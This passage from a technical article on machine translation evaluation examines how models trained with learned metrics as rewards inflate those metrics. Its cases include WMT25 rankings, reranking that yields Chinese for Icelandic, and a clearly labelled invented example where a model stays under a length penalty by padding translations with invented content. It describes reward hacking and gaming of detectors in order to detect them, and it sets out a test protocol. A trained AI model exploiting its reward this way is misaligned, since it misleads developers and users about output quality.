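MINTADJUST scored highest, but it beat uncorrected COMET by only 0.0001 across all rivals and 0.007 against the strongest ones. Switching from COMET to another learned metric would not have helped either. chrF did worst, even though it is the least related to COMET. When comparing the best systems, it scored below 0.5, the minimum guaranteed by always predicting "no difference" (p_m = 0.5).

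The correction improved with other inputs, reaching 0.866 across all rivals when it used only metrics that need references and learned from all the other systems. This was the best of many combinations tried on the same data, so the gain might be smaller in a new test.

MINTADJUST also cannot correct an error that all its inputs share, and a forest trained on ordinary translations learns from few badly degraded ones. MINTADJUST is therefore better suited to mild inflation than to the collapses that penalties are meant to prevent.

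### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system in the 2025 WMT evaluation, was trained with GRPO on a reward much like the evaluation's own metrics. The reward used a large version of xCOMET and GEMBA, a prompt that asks a general-purpose language model to rate translations. For most language pairs, the evaluation's AutoRank score combined a smaller xCOMET, GEMBA with two different language models, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. The organisers had included GEMBA partly to reduce the advantage of systems that use quality-estimation (QE) models to choose their outputs.

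*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking, AutoRank, might favour systems that re-rank their candidates. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), published three months later with the human results, reports that AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 of the 16 language pairs with human ratings. The human raters put it first or tied for first in only two, English to Italian and English to Korean.

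The table shows average human ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. A range such as 8–12 means the ratings could not distinguish the systems in 8th to 12th place. The ranking includes the human reference translations.

| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best other system | Human rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
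| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system, except in Egyptian Arabic. In 10 language pairs, it was the best of the systems that met the limits on size and openness for one of the competition's two tracks. The automatic scores mainly exaggerated its lead over other systems.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's rewards may explain the difference between its rankings by AutoRank and by human raters, but this was not a controlled experiment. Metric interference cannot explain every case. For Maasai, AutoRank used only chrF++, which was not one of the rewards, and still ranked the system first, while the raters ranked it sixth.

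The language model Command A and CommandA-WMT, a version of it with preference training and MBR decoding, come closer to a before-and-after comparison. Both have human ratings in eight language pairs, and CommandA-WMT had the better AutoRank in all eight. Its human ratings were higher in six, including English to Czech, where they rose from 76.4 to 82.6. They fell by 1.2 points for Czech to German and from 74.0 to 34.6 for Egyptian Arabic.

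The organisers ran the original Command A with a generic prompt, so prompting may explain some of the differences. The likely problem in Egyptian Arabic is that systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic instead, and QE models seldom have information about which variety the user requested. A developer who saw only AutoRank would have concluded that the changes helped everywhere.

### When word overlap and learned metrics disagree

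BLEU and chrF can expose some of these failures, but they also understate real improvements. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) show both in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They had Qwen models of five sizes write up to 1,024 translations of each sentence and picked the one CometKiwi scored highest.

For English to Icelandic, all the learned metrics rose as the number of candidates grew, even though they used reference translations. BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model except the largest, correctly reflecting a decline in translation quality. In one example, a single sample scored 0.30 on CometKiwi and the best of 1,024 scored 0.80, but the higher-scoring translation was almost entirely in Chinese instead of Icelandic.

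For English to Japanese, the overlap metrics were misleading. A smaller model always scored below a larger one on these metrics, however many candidates the smaller one had. But when four bilingual raters judged the translations, the 7-billion-parameter model's average rating rose from 44.7 to 67.4 out of 100 with 1,024 candidates, above the 14-billion-parameter model's 60.2 with a single sample. The raters judged only 50 passages per system, but the difference is large.

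Tan and colleagues also reproduced the reinforcement learning method of Feng and colleagues, using a larger CometKiwi as the reward. This allows a useful comparison for translation from English into Chinese:

| 7-billion-parameter Qwen | BLEU | chrF++ | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, one sample | 35.2 | 29.7 | 73.6 |
| Standard model, best of eight by CometKiwi | 35.8 | 30.5 | 77.0 |
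| Trained with CometKiwi as the reward | 27.8 | 24.0 | 78.0 |

Picking the best of eight candidates achieved most of the xCOMET gain from training without lowering BLEU. The trained model may have started from a different version of Qwen, so the comparison is not exact, but it is still an easy baseline to run. If a trained model scores only slightly higher than this baseline on a learned metric and much lower on an overlap metric such as BLEU, the developer should read the outputs before trusting the gain.

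### Using one detector for training and testing

A detector used as a penalty in training can become unreliable for evaluation, just as a metric used as a reward can. Suppose 8% of a model's outputs are in the wrong language, and a language identifier detects nine in ten of them, giving a measured rate of 7.2%. Training with a penalty on the detected errors removes nearly all of them, but the undetected ones still earn high rewards and grow from 0.8% to 6% of outputs. The identifier would then measure a rate close to zero, although the true rate has fallen only to about 6%.

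Liu and colleagues use GlotLID in both WALAR training and the test. In training, it determines which outputs get the reward of −25. In the test, they use it to count wrong-language outputs and to determine which translations get the lowest possible xCOMET, MetricX and Gemini scores. Mixed-language text that GlotLID doesn't flag would therefore escape the penalty, be missing from the error rate and keep its high scores. They also use MetricX both as part of the reward and as a test metric, although the test version uses reference translations.

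The spBLEU gains and the native speakers' preferences do not depend on GlotLID, so they are better evidence that WALAR improved the translations. The reported wrong-language rate of 4.44% is less certain and could be checked with a second language identifier.

The language identifier fastText also needs testing. Kocmi and colleagues used it to find WMT25 systems with more than 10% of outputs in the wrong language. It flagged 13 systems for Serbian in the Latin script, often because it misidentified the text as Croatian or Bosnian. When they converted the same outputs to Cyrillic, fastText identified them as Serbian. For Marathi, however, the flagged outputs did contain a lot of Hindi.

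### A test protocol

The developer should first keep at least one metric and one detector out of every development decision. Using a metric to choose a checkpoint or a penalty weight also causes interference, though less than using it as the reward. Liu and colleagues, for example, used spBLEU to choose the weight of their alignment score, so even spBLEU is not fully independent in their test.

It also helps to test the metrics and detectors on deliberately bad translations. When Kocmi and colleagues tested CometKiwi-XL this way, it gave copied source texts an average of 0.23 and reference translations 0.55. It would therefore detect copying, unlike the QE model that Liu and colleagues used, which gave copied sentences a perfect score. The same test could include translations into a neighbouring language, doubled translations and translations with an invented clause.

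The developer then tests three models on the same new sentences: the starting model, one trained on the reward without the penalty, and one trained with it.

1. Score all three with a learned metric from a different family than the reward, and with chrF or BLEU. A model trained on CometKiwi needs a test metric such as MetricX, since COMET and xCOMET are close relatives of the reward. If the learned metric and the overlap metric disagree, the next steps should show why.

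2. Run a second detector for each penalised error. For language, this could be another identifier or a count of characters from the wrong script. For length, the developer should look at the whole distribution of length ratios, because a model can learn to stop just short of the limit. A person should read a sample of the flagged outputs and a sample of the unflagged ones.

3. Report the rate of each known error separately for each language direction, since an average can hide a collapse in one of them.

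4. List the most frequent outputs, and the word sequences that have become much more common since training began. This can reveal errors that nobody built a detector for, such as stock sentences and invented closing phrases.

5. Have bilingual raters compare the model trained with the penalty with the one trained without it, in random order and without knowing which is which. They should also compare it with the starting model.

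The human studies of RAFT+ and WALAR did not compare models trained with and without the penalty, so they do not isolate its effect. An annotator for Song and colleagues preferred their trained model for 29 of 60 Japanese pages and a prompted model for 13, with 18 ties. The trained model had also undergone supervised fine-tuning, so this result does not show what reinforcement learning added.

Raters also need clear instructions about language and script. In the WMT25 evaluation of Serbian, some raters marked every word as an error when a translation used the Latin script instead of Cyrillic, and their scores for these translations ranged from 10 to 90.

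### How many translations to test

Finding no errors in a test does not mean that the error rate is zero. If a model fails with probability p, independently for each sentence, the chance of seeing no failure in n translations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Translations tested, with no failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
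|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Tang and colleagues measured an average hallucination rate of 0.127% before training. At that rate, a test of 1,000 translations would have a 28% chance of containing no hallucinations.

The table assumes that the detector catches every error. If it catches only a fraction c of them, the limit rises to about 3/(cn). The QE model that Vasileva and Sim tested found 4 of 22 small additions. If it flagged nothing in 1,000 translations, the true rate of such additions could still be as high as 1.6%. Sentences from the same document tend to fail together, which raises the limit further.

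Comparing two models takes more data. A developer needs about 900 translations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a penalty cut an error rate from 5% to 2.5%, and about 4,700 from each for a cut from 1% to 0.5%. Each language direction needs samples of this size.

Ties are the main problem in the human comparison. If raters who have a preference choose the better model 60% of the time, the developer needs about 200 judgements that are not ties. If two-thirds of judgements are ties, as they were for translation into Chinese in the RAFT+ study, the developer needs about 600 sentences. To save effort, the developer can choose sentences that the two models translate differently, as the WMT25 organisers did by selecting the half of their test data with the most varied translations. The developer can use this sample to find which model is better where they differ, but needs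 a random sample to measure error rates.

Testing on more sentences cannot show whether training is reliable, because each training run gives only one chance to observe a collapse. By the same formula, three runs without a collapse are still compatible with a 63% chance of collapse per run.

### An invented example

The following system and all its figures are invented. A developer trains a model to translate from English into German and Czech, with CometKiwi as the reward and a penalty for any translation whose length ratio exceeds 1.4. After training, the average reward has risen from 0.78 to 0.83 and COMET from 84.0 to 86.1. Only 1% of translations exceed the length limit, the same as before, but the average length ratio has risen from 1.09 to 1.22.

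The developer tests 3,000 new sentences in each direction. MetricX has improved slightly, but chrF has fallen from 56.0 to 52.5. Separate figures for the two languages show where the problem is:

| | German: start | German: trained | Czech: start | Czech: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 60.0 | 60.3 | 52.0 | 44.7 |
| Average length ratio | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Length ratio between 1.3 and 1.4 | 4% | 4% | 3% | 41% |
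| Length ratio above 1.4 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Flagged for unmatched words | 5% | 5% | 6% | 34% |

The Czech translations have grown longer but remain just under the limit, so the penalty's own check shows no change. The last row comes from a word-alignment detector that was not used in training. A Czech speaker read 100 of the trained model's flagged translations and found invented content in 80, so at least 27% of all the model's Czech translations contain invented content.

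No complete sentence appears unusually often, but counting word sequences shows that a Czech phrase meaning "which is important for everyone" appears in 412 of the 3,000 translations. The starting model used it twice. CometKiwi evidently overrates this harmless-sounding ending, and the penalty allows it as long as the translation stays short enough.

Raters then compare Czech translations of 300 randomly chosen sentences. They prefer the model trained with the penalty in 38% of cases and the model trained without it in 12%, with ties in the other 50%. When they compare the penalised model with the starting model, they prefer the penalised model in only 25% of cases and the starting model in 45%. The penalty reduced the damage to the Czech translations, but the developer would still have done better not to train on Czech at all. For German, the raters prefer the penalised model in 30% of cases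 and the starting model in 12%.

The developer can keep the new model for German and the old one for Czech while preparing another run. Lowering the Czech length limit alone might only lead to shorter invented passages, so the next reward should also include the alignment score. The alignment detector would then no longer be independent of the reward, so the next test would need a different detector for invented content and new sentences.
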